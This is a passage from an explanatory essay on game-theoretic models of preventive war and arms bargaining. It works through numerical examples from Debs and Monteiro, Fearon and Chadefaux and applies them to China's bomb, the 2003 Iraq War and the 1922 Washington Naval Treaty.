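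They surveyed wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence of attacks meant to prevent an alliance. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because such attacks would also be rare if most alliances did not frighten anyone enough to provoke one. The best example may be China's 1954 shelling of Quemoy and other islands held by the Chinese Nationalists. Many scholars think Beijing was trying to prevent an alliance between the Nationalists and the United States. If so, it failed, since the two signed a defence treaty that December. In their 2022 summary of the published article, Benson and Smith put more emphasis on the danger that the expectation of a defensive alliance can provoke an attack before the alliance is in force and able to deter one.

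In this model, war can occur even though the enemy sees the allies' decision, because the allies may hope to finish before the enemy can act. Debs and Monteiro reach a more optimistic conclusion about investments that a rival can see.

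## When the rival can see the investment

In the two-year example, D attacked because T was going to grow stronger whatever anyone did. In Debs and Monteiro's game, T grows stronger only if it chooses to invest. T is now the investing state, and D is the deterring state, which may attack to stop the investment.

### The game move by move

The first year has four moves:

1. T decides whether to invest. Investing costs it k and gives it a new capability the following year.
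2. D receives a signal. The signal quality, p_s, is the probability that the signal reveals an investment if T has made one. When p_s = 1, D always finds out.
3. D either attacks or offers T a share of this year's prize.
4. T accepts the offer or refuses it. If T refuses, the two fight over this year's prize.

In the second year, T is strong if it invested and D did not attack. Otherwise it is as weak as before. D makes a new offer, T accepts or refuses, and the game ends.

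Only an attack by D stops T from gaining the capability. If T refuses an offer, the fight that follows leaves its programme intact, so T never accepts less this year than the 0.2 it could get by fighting. When T's rise was given, any war this year kept T weak, so T would have given up the whole prize to avoid one. Here T won't concede that much, so a smaller rise is enough to make D attack.

### Three outcomes

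The effect of the investment is δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)], the discounted improvement in T's war payoff. D never offers T more than T could get by fighting, so T gains this amount from the new capability, and D loses the same amount if it lets T acquire the capability. T compares the effect with k, and D compares it with the total loss from preventive war, 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0), which is 0.2 in the example. Suppose k is 0.1 and D sees everything.

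If the investment would raise T's war payoff only from 0.2 to 0.3, its effect is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. That is less than k, so T does not invest, even though D would not attack it for investing.

If the investment would raise T's payoff to 0.35, the effect is 0.135 and T gains more than it spends. D would lose 0.135 by tolerating the programme and 0.2 by attacking it. T therefore invests, and D does not attack.

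If the investment would raise T's payoff to 0.7, the effect is 0.45, well above both costs. D would get 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.07 from tolerating the programme and 1.32 from attacking, so D would attack. T would then have spent 0.1 on a capability it never received, and would end up with 0.28 instead of 0.38. T therefore does not invest, and D has no reason to attack.

The same rise made war certain when T had no choice about rising, but now the two states stay at peace. Peace is worth 1.52 to D, 0.2 more than war. T gets 0.38, the same as it got from war, so D keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. D loses nothing by making its threat, because it never has to carry the threat out.

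### Which promise has to hold

Theorem 1 in Debs and Monteiro generalises this result. When power shifts are endogenous, commitment problems can cause war only if information problems are also present. D attacks a visible programme only if the effect of the investment exceeds the cost of preventive war. T knows this and would waste k on any programme that D was going to destroy, so it starts only the programmes that D will tolerate.

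In the classic models, a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. T cannot credibly promise this in the new game either, because a strong T will take 0.7. But T now only needs D to believe that it will not build that strength, and D does not have to take T's word for this if it can see whether T is building.

In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake wrote that Debs and Monteiro had turned a credible commitment problem into an asymmetric information problem. This is nearly right, but the commitment problem remains, because if T could bind itself never to use its new strength, D would not care whether T was building weapons, secretly or openly. Monteiro more accurately describes the argument as one that "restricts the role of commitment problems".

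### How a visible programme could still lead to war

Theorem 1 holds only if D learns of the investment in time to respond. If T could build its capability instantly at the start of next year, it could not credibly promise to hold back, and D could not stop it in time. The most D could get from peace would again be 1.27. If attacking this year would keep T weak, D would get 1.32 from doing so, and would therefore attack. A chosen rise is thus as dangerous as a given one if D can see it only once it is complete.

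T also has to believe that D will attack, and the game assumes that T knows exactly what an attack would cost D. Suppose T doesn't know this. If D attacks, T loses only the 0.1 it invested, because the peace on offer was worth no more to T than war. If D holds back, T gains 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. T will therefore invest unless it puts the chance of an attack above about 78%. If T puts the chance at 70% and D does attack, they fight over a programme that D could see all along. This is consistent with Theorem 1, since T's ignorance of D's costs is an information problem, but it means visibility alone does not guarantee peace. Most real governments have more to lose from a war than T does here, which should make them more cautious.

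An attack that might fail is a harder case for the theorem. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of stopping the programme, and if it fails, T grows as planned. Attacking brings D 0.6 this year and an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 next year. That is worth 1.14 today, still more than the 1.07 from tolerating the programme, so D attacks. T expects this and invests anyway, because a 40% chance of growing is worth 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 to it and the programme costs only 0.1.

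If T could give up this year's whole prize, D would accept it and this war would not happen. But if the investment would raise T's war payoff to 0.9, and an attack had a 70% chance of working, even the whole prize would not satisfy D, and T would still gain by trying to invest. Benson and Smith's alliances can lead to war for much the same reason, since the allies may succeed before their enemy can stop them. In the repeated version of Debs and Monteiro's game, an attack holds T back for only a limited time, but it never fails outright. So Theorem 1 requires an attack to be reliable, unless we widen the meaning of "information problem" to include not knowing how a battle will turn out.

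The theorem also assumes that T is a single decision-maker. If generals and arms makers control the programme, and would benefit from the contracts and promotions even if D later bombed the site, the threat of bombing will not deter them. T's rise is then effectively given, as with the navy built to save the shipyards, and D may attack even a fully visible programme.

### Sparing a state that refrains

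T has a reason to refrain from investing only if refraining keeps it safe. Schelling argued that coercion needs an assurance as well as a threat, because the other side has to believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. In the game, if T has not invested, D leaves it alone even without a promise, because peace is worth 1.52 to D and war only 1.32.

But a powerful state may want to overthrow a weaker state's government whatever weapons the weaker state has. If D valued overthrowing T's government at an extra 0.3, war would be worth 1.62 to it, and it would attack even if T had no programme. Debs gives several cases in which the weaker side had reason to fear this. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States struggled to convince Saddam Hussein that it would not attack if he cooperated fully with weapons inspectors. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give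 up Libya's nuclear programme after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 rebels with NATO's support overthrew and killed him. When the American national security adviser John Bolton recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had good reason to be sceptical.

The strength that makes D's threat to attack a programme believable can also make its rival doubt that D will hold back if there is no programme. In the example, the threat and the assurance are both believable only if the cost of preventive war is between 0 and 0.45. If the cost is higher, D will not attack the programme. If it is negative, D gains more from the war than the fighting destroys, so it will attack whether or not there is a programme. For the United States, the cost could be too high against the Soviet Union and negative against Iraq.

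Debs nevertheless doubts that weak assurances convincingly explain war once states can bargain. In his model, a weak state that expects its rival to demand more later holds out for better terms now. Sechser has argued that weak states fight to build a reputation for toughness, but Debs points out that this requires the weaker state to think future disputes are more likely than the stronger state does, and it is not clear why the weaker state would think so.

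Debs's own explanation is that the stronger state hopes to crush its opponent and so never have to make concessions. It makes a harsh offer in case the other side is close to collapse, and the weaker state refuses because it hopes to survive the first battle and outlast its rival. This war requires uncertainty about strength or resolve, so it does not contradict Theorem 1. But it can happen without any weapons programme, and a state that does not arm stays weak enough to tempt its rival to try to crush it.

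### China before 1964

The United States watched China build its first atomic bomb and did not attack. Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with Washington over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to trace the American response. By September 1959 the United States had aerial photographs of Lanzhou, where China was building a plant to enrich uranium. In December 1960 American analysts thought China would most probably test a bomb in 1963, and the test came on 16 October 1964.

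One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Another official remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities. His administration sought Soviet help against the programme, but Khrushchev would not cooperate. It also drew up contingency plans for air strikes and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, according to a memorandum of 15 September 1964 among the documents in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*.

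China's case can fit a theory in which states use preventive war to deter visible programmes if the losses from an attack would have outweighed the effect of the bomb, as they do in the example where T's payoff rises only to 0.35. There is some evidence for this explanation. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who studied the question most closely, warned of heavy political damage if Washington acted without Moscow. The outline of Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* places China among the states with loose alliances, and an attacker would have had to consider how the Soviet Union might react.

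But Robert Johnson also thought that the bomb would change rather little. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his study as judging that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries. He expected the United States to face border wars and revolutionary movements much like those it already faced. Still, a State Department study of October 1963 recognised that the bomb would help China deter attacks on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

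In another paper, which Burr and Richelson summarise, Johnson wrote that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme, and that China could rebuild whatever it lost. American knowledge of the programme was also poor. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb and were surprised when China tested one that used uranium. Washington could see that China was investing but did not know exactly what to hit, and an attack based on the same mistake might have left important parts of the programme standing.

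D would tolerate the programme if war were costly, the effect were small or an attack were unreliable. The model can therefore explain the Chinese case easily, which also makes the case weak evidence for it. A harder case would be a government that judged the effect of a rival's programme to be greater than the cost of stopping it, and still did nothing. Kennedy may have come close to that judgement, but he died almost a year before China's first nuclear test. The Johnson administration was fighting an election in 1964 and wanted to avoid a confrontation, which suggests that some of the relevant costs fell on the president and not on the country.

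More strikingly, the model predicts that states will not start visible programmes that would provoke an attack. This is hard to check, because programmes that were never started leave few records. China's secrecy also counts slightly against the claim that Beijing expected Washington to tolerate its bomb. The government announced none of its nuclear institutes and gave its facilities code names or uninformative titles. It may have had several reasons for this, but it would have had less need for secrecy if it had been sure of being left alone.

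## When the investment may stay hidden

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a programme that D is sure to notice never leads to war, because T does not start the programme. Now suppose that D might miss it, so that the signal quality, p_s, is below 1. If T invests, there is a chance of 1 − p_s that D sees nothing until the new capability exists. D also sees nothing if T has not invested, so D can't be certain that T isn't investing when it sees nothing. The signal never gives a false alarm, so if D receives a signal, it knows that T is investing.

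The other numbers stay the same. The effect of the investment is 0.45, the cost of preventive war is 0.2, and the programme costs T k = 0.1.

### How good D's intelligence has to be

Suppose D attacks whenever it catches T investing and otherwise leaves T alone. A programme then brings T 0.45 if D misses it and nothing if D catches it, so on average it is worth (1 − p_s) × 0.45. T refrains if this is no more than the programme would cost:

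(1 − p_s) × effect of the investment ≤ k

In the example, D can deter T without catching every programme, as long as p_s is at least about 0.78. At p_s = 0.8, T has a one-in-five chance of gaining 0.45. Its expected gain is 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 it would have to invest.

Cheaper programmes are harder to deter. If the cost k were 0.05, D would have to detect 89% of them to keep the peace, and if they cost T nothing, D would have to detect them all.

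### Why both states randomise

At p_s = 0.5, a secret programme would be worth 0.225 to T if D attacked only when it had proof, so T would invest. But if D expects T to invest, D will attack even without proof, because attacking brings it 1.32 and tolerating the programme only 1.07. T would then waste its investment. If D expects T not to invest, D prefers peace, which brings it 1.52, and T can then gain by investing.

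If either state were predictable, the other could exploit it, just as goalkeepers learn to dive left against a footballer who always shoots penalties to that side. In equilibrium, T invests with probability q*. When D sees no sign of investment, it offers peace with probability r* and otherwise attacks.

A state randomises only if both options are equally good for it, because otherwise it would pick the better one. So the probability q* must leave D indifferent between attacking and offering peace, and r* must leave T indifferent between investing and refraining.

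When D sees nothing, it still suspects that it may have missed a programme. Attacking always costs D 0.2, and it saves D 0.45 if there is a programme. D is therefore indifferent if it puts the chance of a hidden programme at 0.2/0.45, or 44%. T invests without being noticed with probability q(1 − p_s), and D sees nothing with probability 1 − qp_s. The chance of a programme when D sees nothing is the first of these divided by the second, so D is indifferent when

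q(1 − p_s)/(1 − qp_s) = cost of preventive war/effect of the investment

Solving for q gives

q* = 1/[p_s + (1 − p_s) × effect/cost of preventive war]

At p_s = 0.5 this is 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 2.25), so T invests 62% of the time.

T spends k for certain, and gains the effect of the investment only if D misses the programme and then offers peace. T is indifferent when (1 − p_s) × r × effect = k, which gives

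r* = k/[(1 − p_s) × effect]

This is 0.1/0.225, or 0.44. When D sees nothing, it attacks the other 56% of the time.

Each state's behaviour depends on the other's costs and benefits. If the programme became slightly more expensive, T would invest just as often, but D would offer peace more often.

A government's decision on war can look random to a rival that doesn't know everything behind it, even if the government isn't choosing at random. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, describe a related game in which the attacker never randomises. The attacker knows how good its own intelligence is while its rival can only guess, and this is enough to keep the rival unsure whether an attack will come.

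### How often there is war, and against whom

Peace requires that D sees nothing and then makes an offer. At p_s = 0.5, the probability of this is 0.69 × 0.44 = 0.31, so the probability of war is 0.69. The general formula is

probability of war = 1 − k/[p_s × cost of preventive war + (1 − p_s) × effect]

Some of these are mistaken preventive wars, fought against a state that was not investing. T does not invest in 38% of cases, and D attacks anyway in 56% of those. These mistaken wars occur in 21% of all cases and make up about 31% of the wars.

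If p_s rises to 0.7, the probability of war falls to 0.64, and only 11% of wars are mistaken. Corollary 1 in Debs and Monteiro generalises this. As the signal improves, preventive war becomes possible under fewer conditions and less likely where it remains possible, and a smaller share of wars are mistaken.

However, T invests more often as p_s rises, from 62% of the time at p_s = 0.5 to 73% at p_s = 0.7. The formula for q* shows that this holds whenever the states randomise. They do so only if the effect exceeds the cost of preventive war, and in that case a higher p_s always makes the denominator smaller and q* larger.

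*Known Unknowns* nevertheless says in its main text that better information reduces militarisation. This is true only if the improvement takes D past the threshold of 0.78, where T stops investing altogether. The mistake does not affect Corollary 1, which is not about how often T invests.

T invests more when D has better intelligence, because seeing nothing then reassures D more. D will attack without proof only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance of a hidden programme, and the added reassurance lets T invest more often before D becomes that suspicious. T even ends up with the new capability slightly more often, 16% of the time instead of 14%.

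Near the threshold, a small improvement in intelligence eliminates the risk of war. The probability of war is 0.61 at p_s = 0.77 and zero at p_s = 0.78. The appendix confirms this drop, since its formula for the probability of war applies only when (1 − p_s) × effect is greater than k. Just below the threshold, T invests almost four times in five, and nearly all wars begin after D has caught T investing. Just above it, T gives up the programme because it no longer gains from investing.

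Real governments are unlikely to see such a sharp break, because it requires D to know exactly what the programme costs T. If k varied from one T to another and D could not observe it, some Ts would give up their programmes earlier than others as detection improved, and the risk of war would fall more gradually.

Below the threshold, better intelligence also doesn't raise D's expected payoff. D attacks whenever it catches T investing, for a payoff of 1.32. When D sees nothing, it is indifferent between attacking and offering peace, so it expects 1.32 then too. Raising p_s from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't change D's expected payoff because T invests more often in response. Raising p_s to 0.78, above the threshold, increases it to 1.52. T expects 0.38 in every case, so being able to hide doesn't raise its expected payoff.

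The table compares the three versions of the example.

| | T's rise is given | T chooses and D always sees it | T chooses and D sees it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that T invests | no choice | 0 | 62% |
| Chance of war | 100% | 0 | 69% |
| Share of wars that are mistaken | 0 | no wars | 31% |
| Chance that T ends up stronger | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| D's expected payoff | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
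| T's expected payoff | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

When T chooses whether to arm and D may not see that choice, war is less likely than when T's rise in power is given, but neither state is better off on average. When there is peace, D sometimes finds the following year that T has armed.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion it became clear that he had no such weapons and no consistent programmes to make them. If the stated motive was the real one, this was a mistaken preventive war.

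Many explanations of the Iraq War rely on self-deception in Washington or Baghdad. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that two rational governments could have ended up in it. In their account, Washington thought nuclear weapons would protect Iraq's government from any outside attempt to overthrow it, so the effect of the investment was large. After the easy victory in the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders expected the cost of another war to be low. They also could not establish whether Iraq had a nuclear programme. Saddam agreed in September 2002 to admit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but the results were ambiguous.

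The attacks of 11 September 2001 help explain the timing of the Iraq War. They made the Bush administration more afraid that Iraq might pass a nuclear weapon to terrorists and less trusting of American intelligence. In the example, if D's chance of detecting a weapons programme fell from 80% to 70%, and both states knew this, the probability of war would rise from zero to 64%, even though T's intentions had not changed.

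The model can also explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a preventive war would have been much more harmful to them. These weapons also meant that a North Korean bomb would take away few of Washington's remaining options, so the investment had a smaller effect.

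Discussing American power in their reply to Lake at the Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro write that war becomes more likely as the cost of preventive war falls relative to the shift in power it would avoid. This is true if the lower cost makes D willing to attack at all, as the comparison with North Korea requires. But once the two states are randomising, a lower cost can make war slightly less likely. If the cost falls from 0.2 to 0.15 at p_s = 0.5, T invests less often, only half the time. The probability of war then falls from 69% to 67%, while the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 31% to 42%. So if war with Iraq was already possible, America's great military advantage may better explain why the war was mistaken than why it happened.

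### Lake's objections

In his reply at the Duck of Minerva, Lake questions whether the administration was uncertain at all. He writes that everyone in it was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. If so, the administration acted as though it had full information, even though that information was wrong.

Debs and Monteiro answer that American officials were uncertain whether Saddam was arming, could not rule it out, and could not be sure of catching a later attempt in time. Debs and Monteiro concede that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of evidence that Iraq had no such weapons.

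D attacks without proof if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme exceeds the cost of preventive war divided by the effect of the investment. This threshold is 44% in the example but could be far lower. Debs and Monteiro connect the invasion of Iraq with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. For a 1% suspicion to justify war in the model, the effect of an Iraqi bomb would have to be a hundred times the cost of the invasion. At that ratio, and with p_s = 0.5, T would invest only about 2% of the time, and almost every preventive war would be mistaken.

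The model therefore allows for a war based on very little evidence, but only if the attacker thinks the stakes are extremely lopsided. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that rationalist theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so important. Much of what critics call irrational about the war lies in that judgement.

Lake's strongest objection concerns the cost of the war. The administration defined success as removing Saddam and did not consider that disorder might follow. Lake suspects it may have avoided a realistic estimate because the public would not have supported such an expensive war. In a comment below his post, Elizabeth Saunders, who wrote *Leaders at War*, offers a less cynical explanation. President Bush disdained nation-building, so he never took the years after the invasion into account. A president who thought Iraq's institutions had to change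 might have found the war too costly to start.

Debs and Monteiro could reply that D acts on the cost it expects, which need not be the true cost. That would save the model, but the model would then not explain the most consequential error of the war. Nor would it explain the size of the operation. A post in the Washington Monthly asks how a strike on a few nuclear facilities could be too costly when invading and occupying a country for nearly a decade was not, and points out that the occupation was part of the plan from the outset. One possible answer is that D can bomb a programme only if it knows where it is. If D doesn't know whether there is one, it may have to replace the government to be sure. This explains an invasion better than it explains an attempt to make Iraq a democracy.

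Lake also asks why Saddam did not prove his innocence when war was almost certain. He argues that Saddam was speaking to several audiences and hoped doubt about his weapons would deter Iran and the potentially rebellious Shia majority at home. Debs and Monteiro accept that this may have influenced Saddam, and add that he hoped France or Russia would prevent the invasion, or that American casualties would turn the public against it. But Saddam had been addressing the same audiences for more than a decade, so they doubt this was the fundamental cause of the war.

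In their model, T has no reason to prove that it has not invested. A T that has not invested gets 0.38 whether D attacks or offers peace, because D's offers are never better than war. It would therefore not give up anything to let inspectors in. Saddam Hussein had far more to lose than T does, so answering Lake's question requires adding some further drawback of cooperating to the model.

Debs and Monteiro developed the theory with Iraq in mind, so its fit with many features of the case is weak evidence that it is right. The case does show that a war can look like a product of pure delusion and still have a strategic logic. Lake accepts this, but objects that a rational model that could account for the war is not necessarily the right explanation of it. His objection seems right when it comes to the costs of the occupation.

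### Inspections and false alarms

In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) let a state that wants a bomb open its facilities to full inspection, an option missing from Debs and Monteiro's game. If the state refuses, its enemy consults an imperfect intelligence system and decides whether to launch a pinpoint strike. Inspection does either high or low harm to the suspected state, and only that state knows which. For a similar game, Biran and colleagues list losing face, making the regime look weak and exposing military secrets as examples of such harm.

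This brings much of Lake's explanation into a rational model. If Saddam feared that inspectors would reveal his weakness to Iran and to his enemies at home, he could rationally accept some risk of attack to avoid inspection. Lake could still object that an attack was almost certain by early 2003. The harm Saddam expected from inspection would then have to outweigh his likely loss of power, which seems implausible unless he thought that looking weak was just as dangerous, or misjudged what the United States would do.

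Jelnov and colleagues find that less accurate intelligence makes the attacker more aggressive, and highly accurate intelligence makes it more restrained. The same happens in Debs and Monteiro's game. When D sees nothing, it attacks 56% of the time at p_s = 0.5 and 26% at p_s = 0.7.

Unlike D's signal, intelligence in these inspection models can raise false alarms. Suppose one suspect in twenty is building a bomb, and the intelligence is right 90% of the time whether or not a suspect is building one. Of 1,000 suspects, 50 are builders and 45 of them set off the alarm, but so do 95 of the 950 innocent ones. An alarm is then right only about a third of the time. According to Biran and colleagues, an attacker with fairly accurate intelligence in the 2017 model therefore attacks after only some alarms and never without one. An attacker with less accurate intelligence attacks after every alarm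 and sometimes without one.

This can lead to what Jelnov and colleagues call a tragic outcome. The suspected state builds no bomb but refuses inspection, and its enemy attacks even though its intelligence system correctly detects no bomb. The enemy knows that its system often misses bombs, so this result does not reassure it enough to hold back.

False alarms also make these models match Iraq better in one respect. In Debs and Monteiro's game, D attacks an innocent T only when it has seen nothing, so it can never be wrongly convinced that it has found a programme. If the signal can be wrong in both directions, a government can honestly become quite confident of something false, which is closer to what Lake describes. But this fits Iraq only if the Bush administration read its intelligence honestly, which its critics dispute.

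A state may also refuse because it wants to be attacked. In *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) consider a state without a bomb that wants to provoke a strike, because an unjustified attack would win it support at home and abroad. This motive is hard to believe of Saddam, who faced a full invasion, but more plausible for a government that expects a limited raid.

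Some governments may try to deter rivals by leaving them unsure whether they have a bomb. In an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström, as Biran and colleagues describe it, a state can refuse inspection and let its enemy suspect that it already has one. An enemy that is afraid to attack a nuclear power then holds back, and the state avoids the expense of building a bomb. More ambiguity can make building less likely in that model, but never in Biran and colleagues' model, where the enemy attacks to destroy any bomb the state might have. Saddam may have hoped that ambiguity would deter Iran, only for it to lead the United States to attack.

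In Biran and colleagues' model, the suspected state can also disrupt its enemy's intelligence while building a bomb. Better technology for doing this makes the enemy more willing to attack, which lowers the suspected state's expected payoff from refusing inspection and makes that state more likely to open its facilities. The suspected state would be better off if it could commit to never using the technology.

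## Bargains that limit power itself

In the games described so far, the two states bargain only over the prize. But governments also negotiate over the sources of power, as when they trade territory, withdraw troops from borders or limit the size of fleets. If states can choose to have more power, they can also agree to have less, so it is less obvious why one state's rise should ever lead to war.

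### Losing territory slice by slice

Land, like the mountain pass in the earlier example, is valuable in itself and also makes its holder stronger. Fearon's 1996 model shows that a state usually won't fight over the first village, even if conceding it could lead to the loss of everything.

In each period of the model, A announces a division of the territory, and B either accepts it or goes to war, which eliminates the loser. A's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, so land it has just taken does not help it yet.

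Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and both start with half. All the land is worth 1 a year, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and war would cost B 1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If A demands 0.51 of the land, B gets 0.49 this year and can still fight next year, when war will be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9. Accepting is worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4, so B gives in. A can take another hundredth of the land the following year for the same reason, and after about fifty years B has no land left, without a war.

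In general, A can take c_B(1 − δ)² in each period, where c_B is B's cost of war. If land had no effect on power, A could take 0.1 at once and then nothing more. B resists harder when it knows each loss will weaken it, so A needs ten years to take the same 0.1. But B will always give in to a small enough demand rather than fight.

Whether B disappears depends on how much the land changes the odds of winning. Suppose each extra hundredth of the land adds half a percentage point to a state's chance of winning. The process then stops when A holds 0.7 of the land, whatever the starting division, unless B had almost nothing at the start. If each hundredth adds two points, A absorbs B when A starts with more than 0.4 of the land and shrinks to almost nothing when it starts with less. Scholars call the first case defence-dominant and the second offence-dominant.

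War becomes possible when a small concession causes a large jump in the other side's power. Suppose A and B hold opposite banks of a river, each with half the land, and all the land is worth 10 if held permanently. A has the better army and would win a war with probability 0.7, but a foothold on the far bank would make its victory certain. War costs each side 1. A expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from war and only 5 from keeping its half, so it will fight unless B offers it something. B expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from war. If B gives up even a strip of its bank, it keeps about 0.5 this year and loses everything next year, so it fights instead. Both would prefer a border that permanently gave A 0.65 of the land to war, but B can't trust A to stop there. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as strategic territory of this kind.

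Territory that the states cannot divide finely enough has a similar effect. However small the pieces, a sufficiently patient B will fight rather than give one up to a state that would otherwise attack. If the two states are equally good at turning resources into strength, such wars happen only when power is moderately out of balance, because equal states have nothing to gain from fighting and a very weak state does not try to fight.

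### Trading away the capability

In Fearon's model, the same land provides both income and strength, so the states cannot bargain over one without the other. Chadefaux separates the two in a two-period model, where an offer specifies each state's territory and the share of military capabilities it will hold until the next period. Those shares determine each state's chance of winning if they fight in that next period. Every equilibrium of this game is peaceful, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

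The proof relies on an offer A can always make: divide the territory according to the current odds of winning a war, and leave the balance of capabilities as it is. In both periods, each state then gets what it could expect to win by fighting, without the costs of war. Since both prefer this to war, A never gains by making an offer that B would reject.

In the two-year example with a given rise, T's war payoff was going to increase from 0.2 to 0.7. D attacked because even getting the whole prize this year would not have made up for that increase. Suppose T can now scrap some of the sources of its future strength. If it scraps enough to hold next year's war payoff down to 0.64, and also gives D the whole prize this year, D gets 1 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 1.32 from peace, as much as it expects from war. T gives up only a small part of its rise and gets 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58, compared with 0.38 from war.

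This works because T doesn't have to promise to behave well next year. It will still demand everything its strength allows, but it will have less strength, and D knows this before deciding whether to attack.

Chadefaux concludes that a large, rapid shift in power between two states is not enough to explain a war. This assumes that the states can set the balance of capabilities at any level and that both can see it. If an agreement could not limit part of T's growth, and T had nothing else to give up to offset it, the commitment problem would return. A state cannot hand over morale, training or military doctrine, for example. Chadefaux answers that these matter mainly in combination with weapons and other material resources, so a state with an excellent army can compensate by giving up more equipment. That seems right for moderate differences in quality, but less so if a small, skilled force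 can defeat a large one.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

One of Chadefaux's examples is the naval treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in 1922. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none" and had the economy to do it. Japan was also expanding its fleet. In 1919 Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, compared relations between Britain and the United States with those between England and Germany before the war.

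The United States, the fastest-growing naval power, called the conference itself. The treaty limited the fleets of all five countries and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Battleships suit this kind of bargain unusually well because a rival can count them and a government that has scrapped them needs years to build replacements.

It is harder to show that the treaty prevented a war. In 1927, five years after the signing, the head of the American department in Britain's Foreign Office still wrote that war with the United States was not "unthinkable". Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s and attacked both countries in 1941. The case is good evidence that rising states sometimes agree to limit their power, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have had to fight.

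Chadefaux argues that such bargains are more common than they look, because states often hold back quietly when they expect a build-up to alarm others. This is probably true, but it is hard to check because build-ups that never started, such as weapons programmes, are hard to count.

### When states cannot trade power

A state that scraps weapons loses some security, but one that gives up land or industry also becomes poorer. Chadefaux suggests that China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. In these cases, peace can depend on how much each state cares about the future. Fearon assumed that both care equally, but Chadefaux shows that war can occur if the rising state is less patient than its rival.

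Suppose states A and B would each win a war this year with probability 0.5, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting. B is better at turning land into strength. Next year A will have no chance of winning unless it holds more than 0.6 of the land. Above that share, its chance rises steadily, reaching 1 only if it holds all the land. If A values the two years equally, it needs at least 0.69 of the land now to prefer peace. If B also values them equally, it will give A up to 0.71, because it will get most of the land back next year. But if B cares only about this year, it will give no more than 0.55, and they fight.

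Chadefaux speculates that autocrats are more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. He admits that nobody can observe discount factors directly, so this is little more than a guess.

Other states can also prevent such a bargain. If B disarms to reassure C, it becomes weaker against A, which can then demand more. When the dispute with A matters enough, B may prefer to fight C, even though all three states know everything about each other. The problem gets worse with each additional neighbour. The Washington treaty avoided some of it by limiting five navies at once. However, Chadefaux leaves alliances out of his three-state model, and an ally might replace the strength B gives up.

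Domestic opponents may also object. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed another naval agreement in London that much of the army and the political right regarded as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him. Even if a leader survives the bargain, a successor may not respect it.

Finally, some capabilities cannot be divided. A state cannot give up half of its first nuclear weapon, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to prevent an attack and one so large that it would then have to fear its rival.

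### Paying a state not to arm

A treaty on battleships is fairly easy to enforce because a new battleship takes years to build and rivals can see the work. If T can arm in secret, a treaty holds only if T is willing to refrain from arming every year. Debs and Monteiro study this problem in the infinite-horizon version of their game, which repeats the moves from the first year of the two-year game in every period. An attack disarms T for N periods, after which T can try to arm again.

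In the two-year game, D never offered T more than T could get by fighting. When the game has no final year, D can give T more than that and stop if it sees signs of a programme. Debs and Monteiro find that peace holds when the concessions that stop the investment take less from D than war would, averaged over the N periods for which war disarms T.

For example, suppose both states are so patient that only their average yearly payoffs matter. D detects an attempt by T to arm nine times in ten, and if D misses it, T becomes strong for good. By trying to arm, T gets a 10% chance of 0.7 a year and otherwise stays at 0.2, which averages 0.25. D can therefore keep T from arming by giving it 0.25 a year, which is 0.05 more than T could get by fighting. Each war destroys 0.2. If an attack disarms T for two years, the losses from war average 0.1 a year, and D prefers to concede the extra 0.05. If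 an attack disarms T for ten years, the losses average only 0.02 a year, and D prefers to attack.

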